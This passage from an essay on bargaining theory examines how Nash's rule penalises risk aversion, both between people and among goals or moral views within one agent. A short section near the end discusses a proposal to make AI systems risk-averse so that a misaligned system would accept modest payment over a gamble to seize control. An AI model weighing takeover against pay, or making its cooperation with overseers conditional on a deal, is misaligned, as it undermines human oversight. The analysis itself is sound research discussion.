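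The pattern in the table doesn't always hold, though. Dev, who cares most about his first $25, gets $37.50 when bargaining with a risk-neutral opponent, and his probability equivalent for that amount is exactly 50%. A risk-neutral person in his place would get $50 and also have a probability equivalent of 50%. Dev therefore gets $12.50 less without a higher probability equivalent to make up for it. Nash's rule does guarantee that neither party's probability equivalent falls below 50%.

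The scale also doesn't measure how much is at stake for Kira compared with Leon. It only places an agreement between one person's worst and best outcomes. Kira's probability equivalent for $85.46 is 56%, because the first $85 does more for her than the rest of the $200 would. That could mean she is easily satisfied, but it could equally mean she needs the money badly, which is usually a reason to give someone more.

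### Envy

The cautious person can object to his smaller share regardless of what utility measures. He and a bold person rank sure amounts the same way, and both would rather have $50 than $33.33. If the arbitrator awards bold people $50 but awards him $33.33 in the same position and against the same opponent, he would prefer their treatment to his own. This is the envy that Peters described.

The cautious person can object to getting $33.33 instead of $50 without comparing his utility with anyone else's, because he judges both amounts by his own ranking. Pointing out that he values $33.33 highly doesn't answer his objection, because he values $50 even more.

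He can also envy his opponent, who gets $66.67. When two people divide a sum of money, the only efficient division in which neither envies the other is the equal one. With several goods, other divisions can also avoid envy, but Nash's rule can still choose one that doesn't. In the earlier example, Cara got 60% of the cask of wine, and Ben got the other 40% and all the flour. On the scale that represents Cara's ranking, where the whole cask counts for 2 and the flour for 1, her bundle is worth 1.2 and Ben's 1.8. If she got all the wine and Ben got all the flour, neither would want to swap.

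How much weight envy deserves is a separate question. By the envy test, the split is unfair to the cautious person, but in the extreme case, meeting the test would require an arbitrator to take $49 from someone who values it a great deal and give it to someone who barely notices. The test also doesn't account for need. If Kira and Leon each got $100, neither would prefer the other's share of the $200, but Kira would still have $200 in total and Leon more than a million.

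### Does an equal fraction of the best outcome help?

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule equalises probability equivalents, so it seems the natural rule for anyone who thinks money is the wrong measure. Under Nash's rule, a party with square-root utility could still point out that his probability equivalent was 58% and his opponent's was 67%, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both 62%.

This rule does little for anyone worried about the money. The person with square-root utility still gets only $38.20, and some people, like Eva, get less than under Nash's rule. Kira gets $86.52, about a dollar more than under Nash's rule. Measured in utility, she and Leon are each 57% of the way from disagreement to having the whole $200, but even the whole $200 matters little to Leon. The envy complaint also still applies, because a bold person in Kira's seat would get $100.

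Mariotti argues that Nash's rule is the fairer of the two, using a standard from Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. The standard assumes that people's gains are comparable. An agreement is unfair if some other agreement would increase both the larger gain and the smaller gain, regardless of who gets which. An arbitrator who doesn't know the right units for comparing people can't check this directly, but he can be sure of never failing the test if he follows Nash's rule. The rule chooses the agreement with the largest product of gains, and an agreement that was better in this sense would have a larger product, whoever got which gain. Mariotti proves that no other scale-invariant rule gives the same assurance.

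The division of $100 between a person with square-root utility and a risk-neutral opponent shows how the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can fail. Suppose the whole sum is really worth 93% as much to the opponent as to the cautious person. In common units, the two rules then produce these gains:

| Rule | Cautious person | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.577 | 0.620 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.575 |

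The larger gain is higher under Nash's rule (0.620 against 0.618), and so is the smaller one (0.577 against 0.575).

This result is elegant, but it does little to defend the smaller share. In this example, the Nash agreement beats the other one only if the true figure lies between about 92.7% and 93.4%. The standard is also deliberately weak, and very different agreements can all pass it. Mariotti applies it to gains over disagreement, so the comparison leaves out Leon's million. An arbitrator could meet the standard, and Kira would still have her original complaint.

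### Whose extra dollar is worth more?

Many people's first thought is that the money would do more good for Kira than for Leon. If both have logarithmic utility on a common scale, another dollar at the Nash agreement is worth about 5,400 times as much to Kira as to Leon. Dividing the money on this basis requires assuming that their utilities can be meaningfully compared. Nash's rule is scale invariant, so it doesn't use such comparisons.

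Mariotti thinks these comparisons are meaningful but that an arbitrator can rarely make them in practice. He quotes Jon Elster and John Roemer, who liken the problem to finding out whether it was raining when Caesar crossed the Rubicon, a question that has an answer we may never learn.

Even with a common scale, one still has to choose a rule for dividing the $200. The table shows how much Kira would get under several rules.

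| Rule | Kira's amount |
|---|---|
| Nash | $85.46 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $86.52 |
| Relative utilitarian | $82.05 |
| Highest total utility, on the common scale | $200 |
| Equal utility gains, on the common scale | $0.02 |

The last row comes from the egalitarian solution. Two cents raises Kira's utility by as much as nearly $200 raises Leon's, so equalising their gains gives Leon almost everything. Helping Kira therefore requires comparing how much each dollar adds, or how well off the two are overall, and not just how much each gains. The relative utilitarian solution needs no facts about the common scale because it stipulates that the whole $200 counts equally for both, which is a strange stipulation when one is a pauper and the other a millionaire.

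A rule that gives money to whoever gains more from it also assumes that the utility curve, which comes from choices among gambles, measures benefit. That seems reasonable for Kira, because her caution reflects what $100 can buy when she has little else. It would be wrong in Iris's case, because she weights probabilities pessimistically but values every dollar the same. An arbitrator who saw only her choices among gambles might conclude that she needed the first dollars badly.

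### Are people answerable for their caution?

Suppose another millionaire, Mona, takes Kira's place. She needs the money no more than Leon does, but by temperament she feels the same way about gains as Kira does, so her utility gain from x dollars is also ln(1 + x/100). Most people would find Kira's complaint stronger than Mona's. But the feasible set and the disagreement point are the same in both cases, so any rule based only on them must give Mona the same amount as Kira, which is $85.46 under Nash's rule.

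Whether Mona has a complaint depends on whether people should bear the consequences of their own attitudes to risk. In much of life they do. Cautious people pay for insurance and turn down investments that would, on average, have made them richer, and few would call this an injustice. One might say that if Mona's caution is part of her character, she should accept the smaller share it brings. But nobody chooses a temperament from scratch, and an inborn dislike of risk could plausibly count among the native endowments that Rawls wanted to keep out of political justice.

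The comparison with insurance is weaker than it looks, however. Someone who buys insurance pays a premium to get rid of a risk. When the sum being divided is certain, the cautious party seems to give up money and get nothing back. A defender could say that he buys protection against a breakdown in the talks, but the amount he gives up doesn't depend on how likely a breakdown is. A person with square-root utility would pay 67 cents to insure his $33.33 against a 1% chance of loss and about 7 cents if the chance were 0.1%, but he falls $16.67 short of an equal split in either case.

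When an agreement exposes people to risk, it seems right for their attitudes to risk to count. In a case like Roth and Rothblum's, where one project would cost a party $100, that party's caution halved the chance of the loss. The party had to bear the risk, so it's hard to see why its dislike of losing should have been ignored. But anyone who objects to threat advantage has to be consistent about cases where caution helps. In the toss for an indivisible $100, the person with square-root utility had a 62% chance of winning only because he was more reluctant than his bolder opponent to give up a sure $20. The opponent could fairly ask why that should leave him with less than an even chance.

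An arbitrator who based the division on the risk attitudes people reported would also penalise honesty, because cautious people could avoid the smaller share by claiming to be risk neutral.

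## What changes when the parties are parts of one agent, or values to be combined?

A single decision-maker can have conflicting goals, such as working for a cause and playing video games, or can give some credence to each of several moral views. One way to settle such conflicts is to treat the decision-maker's components, meaning its subagents, goals or moral views, as parties to a bargain and apply a weighted form of Nash's rule. A component with a more concave utility function then gets less, for the same mathematical reasons that a cautious person does. But the case for or against this outcome is different, because components don't negotiate and, in most cases, no separate person receives the smaller share.

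### Two proposals

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant calls his version geometric rationality. Each component has a weight w and a utility function that runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. The agent chooses the option with the highest value of

E[u₁]^w₁ · E[u₂]^w₂ · … ,

where E[u₁] is the first component's expected utility. The formula averages over chance in the ordinary way and multiplies only across components. If zero is the disagreement point, this is the weighted Nash solution. In one of Garrabrant's examples, a person who is two-thirds committed to saving the world and one-third to playing video games ends up dividing the available time in the same proportions.

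Geometric rationality departs from expected utility theory in how the whole agent chooses. Garrabrant imagines a couple, Alice and Bob, who would choose Boston over Atlanta if those were the only options. Bob then learns he has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like much better than either city. They decide to take the job if he gets it and otherwise to move to Atlanta, Alice's favourite. The table adds utilities that fit this story, with Alice and Bob weighted equally.

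| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The independence axiom of expected utility theory forbids this reversal, because adding the same chance of California to both plans shouldn't change which is better. Garrabrant rejects the axiom. Because Bob does so well in the worlds where he gets the job, fairness favours Alice in the others, and the couple keep favouring her even after the job falls through.

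The second proposal concerns moral uncertainty. Nick Bostrom and others have suggested that an agent unsure which moral theory is right should decide as if the theories had sent delegates to a parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, make one version of this idea precise. They use a form of Nash's solution instead of voting, weighting each theory by the agent's credence in it.

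The main alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means averaging how good each option is according to each theory, again weighted by credence. Averaging requires a common scale, and a theory on which the stakes are enormous can then determine the decision even if the agent thinks it almost certainly false. In a working paper with the same title, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023) found bargaining somewhat less prone to this "fanaticism" but tentatively preferred expected choiceworthiness overall. In the published version, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a form of expected choiceworthiness that compares theories by the structure of their scales, for example by treating the distance from worst option to best as equal for every theory. They leave open whether that or bargaining is better.

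In both proposals, a component's attitude to risk affects the outcome through the curvature of its utility function. Garrabrant's example of a conflict between saving the world and playing video games doesn't show this, because both utilities are linear in the time spent. But a moral view could easily have a curved utility function. On some views of charity, for example, giving away the first tenth of one's income fulfils most of one's duty, and further gifts add little.

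### Curvature works like a lower weight

Suppose several components share one resource, such as time or money, and each cares only about the fraction it gets. Component i has weight wᵢ and utility yᵢ^aᵢ, where a lower a means more caution, and failure to agree would leave every component with nothing. The logarithm of the weighted Nash product is then

w₁a₁·ln y₁ + w₂a₂·ln y₂ + …

At the maximum, moving a little of the resource from one component to another can't raise this sum, so wᵢaᵢ/yᵢ must be the same for all. Since the fractions add up to 1, component i's share is

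yᵢ = wᵢaᵢ / Σ wⱼaⱼ.

Each component's exponent and weight affect the division only through their product. With three equally weighted components and exponents of 1, 1 and 1/4, the shares are 44%, 44% and 11%. An agent who gives three such moral views equal credence would therefore divide its budget as if it gave the cautious view a credence of 11%. Someone who saw only the budget couldn't tell whether that view's share was small because of its caution or because the agent gave it little credence.

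Garrabrant's argument for the Nash solution might seem to justify these shares. In any such problem, utilities can be rescaled so that the Nash solution maximises both their weighted average, as a utilitarian wants, and the lowest utility, as an egalitarian wants. In the example, this means multiplying the linear components' utilities by 2.25 and the cautious component's by about 1.73. Each component then has a utility of 1, and no other division has a higher average or minimum.

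But the units depend on the solution. One first finds the division with the largest product, then chooses the scale on which everyone is equally well off at that division. Such units exist for any amount of curvature, including an amount that leaves the cautious component with 1% of the resource. So the agreement between the utilitarian and the egalitarian is not independent evidence that 11% is a fair share.

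The relative utilitarian solution doesn't restore equal shares either. With equal weights, it gives the cautious component 15.7% of the resource and allows any split of the rest between the two linear components.

A designer who wants equal shares can make each component's weight proportional to 1/a. In the example, the weights become 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and each component gets a third. Within this family of functions, the reported exponent then no longer affects the share, so components have no incentive to report linear utility. For utility functions of other shapes, the right correction depends on how much of the resource the component already gets.

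### A component that is soon satisfied

One defence of the smaller share is that the cautious component doesn't need more. This is right if the component can be fully satisfied. Suppose its utility rises linearly until it has 20% of the resource and is flat after that. Alongside two equally weighted linear components, it gets 20%, which is all it can use, and the others get 40% each. If it needed half the resource to be satisfied, it would get a third, the same as the others. It always gets at least an equal share or all it can use, whichever is smaller.

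With a power function, more of the resource always adds some utility, so the defence is weaker. The table shows how much utility the cautious component loses under the 44–44–11 division, as a fraction of what it would get from the whole resource.

| | Utility from a third | Utility under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each linear component | 33% | 44% |
| Component with a = 1/4 | 76% | 58% |

The cautious component loses 18 percentage points and each of the others gains 11. It is still closer to its best outcome than the others are to theirs, but the loss isn't small. As with two people dividing money, the defence is more persuasive when the curvature is extreme.

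Such percentages can also mislead if the curve comes from choices among gambles. A person may be reluctant to gamble with lives even though they value the thousandth life saved as much as the first, and a small budget would then fall far short of their charitable goal. If they instead believe that a modest gift fulfils most of their duty, the curve does describe how much remains to be done.

### Components cannot walk out

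An agent's goals and moral views can't leave the agent to negotiate on their own, as a person can leave arbitration. There are no negotiations within a single agent that could fail, so the cautious component's weak bargaining position gives the agent no reason to neglect it.

This needs some qualification for human beings. In Garrabrant's story, the part of the person that wants to save the world at first takes all of the person's time, and the arrangement doesn't last. People abandon plans that leave no room for something they care about, so a neglected goal can have some leverage. But that leverage presumably depends on how strongly and often the desire returns, and there's no obvious reason why a desire with a linear utility function should be harder to suppress than one with a curved function. Alice and Bob, by contrast, are two people, either of whom could leave, so the arguments about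 fairness between people apply to them.

Someone who combines values can still defend Nash's rule by its axioms. Scale invariance is especially attractive here because nobody knows how to compare a unit of one moral theory's value with a unit of another's. But de Koster and colleagues proved, for two parties, that anyone who accepts scale invariance, Pareto optimality, individual rationality and contraction independence must also accept that risk aversion is a disadvantage.

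The rule also needs a disagreement point, which the designer has to choose when no actual breakdown is possible. This choice affects how much risk aversion reduces a component's share. The table gives the share of a component with square-root utility when the only other component has linear utility and the same weight.

| What happens in the imagined disagreement | Cautious component's share |
|---|---|
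| Neither component gets anything | 33.3% |
| A fair coin toss gives one component the whole resource | 36.9% |
| Each component gets half | 50% |

In the second case, the toss gives each component half of its maximum utility. Nash's rule then maximises (√y − 0.5)(0.5 − y), where y is the cautious component's share. In the third case, the components can't gain by bargaining over a single resource, so each keeps its half regardless of the curvature of its utility function.

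The last row resembles the approach to moral uncertainty that *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) explores. Each theory first gets a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and representatives of the theories then bargain. Bargaining is useful only when two theories can both gain from a trade. A cautious theory can still get less favorable terms, but if it keeps its original budget when bargaining fails, it can't end up worse off by its own standards than if it hadn't traded. The initial division is hard to justify, because dividing resources by credence already answers part of the question that the bargaining was supposed to settle.

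Separate agents that can refuse a deal are ordinary bargainers, and some people want to make such agents risk-averse on purpose. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to have diminishing marginal utility for resources, so that a system with harmful goals would prefer modest pay to a risky attempt to seize control. In the main example, the system's utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. Suppose it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and a promise of payment has a 51% chance of being kept. An offer of about $394 would then be enough to secure its cooperation, however much it could gain by rebelling. An outsider couldn't win it over even by offering the whole universe if the system thought the outsider's promise had a 50% chance or less of being kept. The proposal doesn't draw on bargaining theory, but the risk aversion it relies on would be a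 severe disadvantage under Nash's rule. If this system and a risk-neutral party had to divide $1 million, and both got nothing if they failed to agree, the system would get about $921 under the rule. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying much more than the minimum, partly as a margin for error and partly because AI systems may deserve moral consideration. It also suggests that developers could tell the systems they are willing to negotiate.

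### When the components want different things

Two components can be compared in risk aversion only if they rank sure outcomes the same way, and they usually don't, which is why they conflict. If one moral view is about saving lives and another is about keeping promises, there may be nothing of which more is better on both views, and then neither can be called more risk-averse than the other. One might conclude that the disadvantage of risk aversion disappears as well.

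It doesn't, because the theorem compares a component with a more cautious version of itself. Suppose a component's utility is u, with disagreement at zero, and someone replaces it with √u. The ranking of sure outcomes stays the same. But

(√u)^w = u^(w/2),

so for every choice among sure outcomes the replacement has exactly the same effect as halving the component's weight. This holds for lives, promises or anything else. A designer who knows only how a moral view ranks sure outcomes therefore doesn't know how much influence the view will have, even after fixing its weight. The designer must also decide how the view would rank gambles, and many moral views have little to say about that.

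The correction by 1/a fails when there is no common resource, because a must be measured in some quantity, and there may be no suitable quantity or more than one. Suppose a person has two equally weighted goals, to see as many species of bird as possible and to spend as many days as possible at the piano. Utility is linear in species for the first goal and in days for the second. If the number of species seen grows with the square root of the days spent looking, Nash's rule gives birdwatching a third of the days.

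The birdwatching goal has an exponent of one half when measured in days, so the correction would double its relative weight and give it half the days. But the exponent is one half because each further day turns up fewer new species, not because the person is cautious about seeing birds. If the goal is measured in species, the exponent is 1 and no correction is needed. Whether the goal should get half the time depends on what the person meant by giving the two goals equal weight, which can't be determined from the utility functions.

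With two resources, a single weight may not equalise both. Suppose the first component's utility is t^(1/2)·m^(1/4), where t is its fraction of the time and m its fraction of the money, and the second's is t^(1/2)·m^(1/2). Equal weights divide the time equally but give the first component only a third of the money. Doubling its relative weight equalises the money but gives it two-thirds of the time. It is also unclear whether the money should be divided equally, since the first component cares less about money, relative to time, than the second does. Equal shares are a natural standard for dividing one thing that everyone wants, but they are much less appealing when tastes differ.

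### Does a joint policy insure the cautious component?

An agent often has to plan before it knows its budget. If its components bargain over a policy that covers every budget it might have, a bold component can take on risk that a cautious one would rather avoid. A defender of Nash's rule could say that the cautious component gets a smaller share in exchange for this insurance.

Suppose the budget is equally likely to be 50 or 150. One component has utility √y for an amount y, the other has linear utility, and the two have equal weights. If they bargain after learning the budget, the cautious component gets a third of it, either 16.7 or 50. It values this gamble as much as a sure 31.1. If they bargain over policies in advance, Nash's rule gives it a sure 33.3, and the linear component bears all the variation, getting 16.7 or 116.7. The linear component averages 66.7 whether they bargain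 before or after learning the budget, so bargaining in advance helps the cautious component without making the linear one worse off.

The gain from insurance is small compared with what the cautious component gives up. With half of each budget, the component would get 25 or 75, which it values as much as a sure 46.7.

| What the cautious component gets | Equivalent sure amount |
|---|---|
| A third of each budget | 31.1 |
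| Nash's rule over policies | 33.3 |
| Half of each budget | 46.7 |
| Nash's rule, if disagreement means half of each budget | 48.3 |

The last row shows that the cautious component could get insurance for much less. If each component starts with a claim to half of every budget and they then bargain over policies, the cautious component exchanges its uncertain half for a sure 48.3. It gives up 1.7 on average, which the linear component gains for bearing the risk. When disagreement leaves both with nothing, the cautious component ends up 16.7 below the average of an equal share, and most of that difference isn't a payment for insurance.

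The cautious component can gain more from insurance than it loses from its smaller share if the budget is usually small and occasionally enormous. Suppose the budget is 40 with a probability of 99% and 6,040 with a probability of 1%, so that the average is again 100. Half of each budget is now worth only as much to the cautious component as a sure 24.8, because most of the average comes from the unlikely larger budget. Nash's rule over policies still gives it a sure 33.3, so it is better off than under an equal division without insurance. It would get 36.8 if it could bargain from a claim to half of each budget instead of the harsher disagreement point.

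The insurance works only if the agent keeps to the policy after learning the budget. If it bargained again at that point, it would give the cautious component a third of the actual budget. This would raise the component's amount from 33.3 to 50 if the budget were 150, and reduce it to 16.7 if the budget were 50. Garrabrant's couple show the necessary commitment when they move to Atlanta as planned after losing the chance of California.

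The outcome also depends on how an agent is divided into components. Garrabrant returns to the person who wants to save the world and play video games, and supposes that there are five equally likely kinds of world, in which efforts to save the world are one, two, three, four and five times as effective. If the wish to play is a single component whose utility depends only on total playing time, the weighted Nash solution puts all the play into the two worlds where those efforts are least effective. He finds this unfair to the wish to play, because play in one world doesn't satisfy the wish to play in another. So he replaces that component with five, one for each world, that share its weight of one third. The person then plays all the time in the world where the efforts are least effective, half the time in the next, and a third, a quarter and a fifth of the time in the other three.

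The same step changes the insurance example by replacing the cautious component with two linear ones, each with half its weight. One cares only about what happens if the budget is 50, and the other only about what happens if it is 150. The original linear component still cares about its average over both cases. Nash's rule over policies then gives each new component 50 in its own case.

The agent again sets aside the same amount whatever the budget turns out to be, but that amount is 50 instead of 33.3. If the designer represents a concern for steady provision with a curved utility function, the average amount falls by a third. Representing the concern with separate components for separate circumstances avoids this loss.
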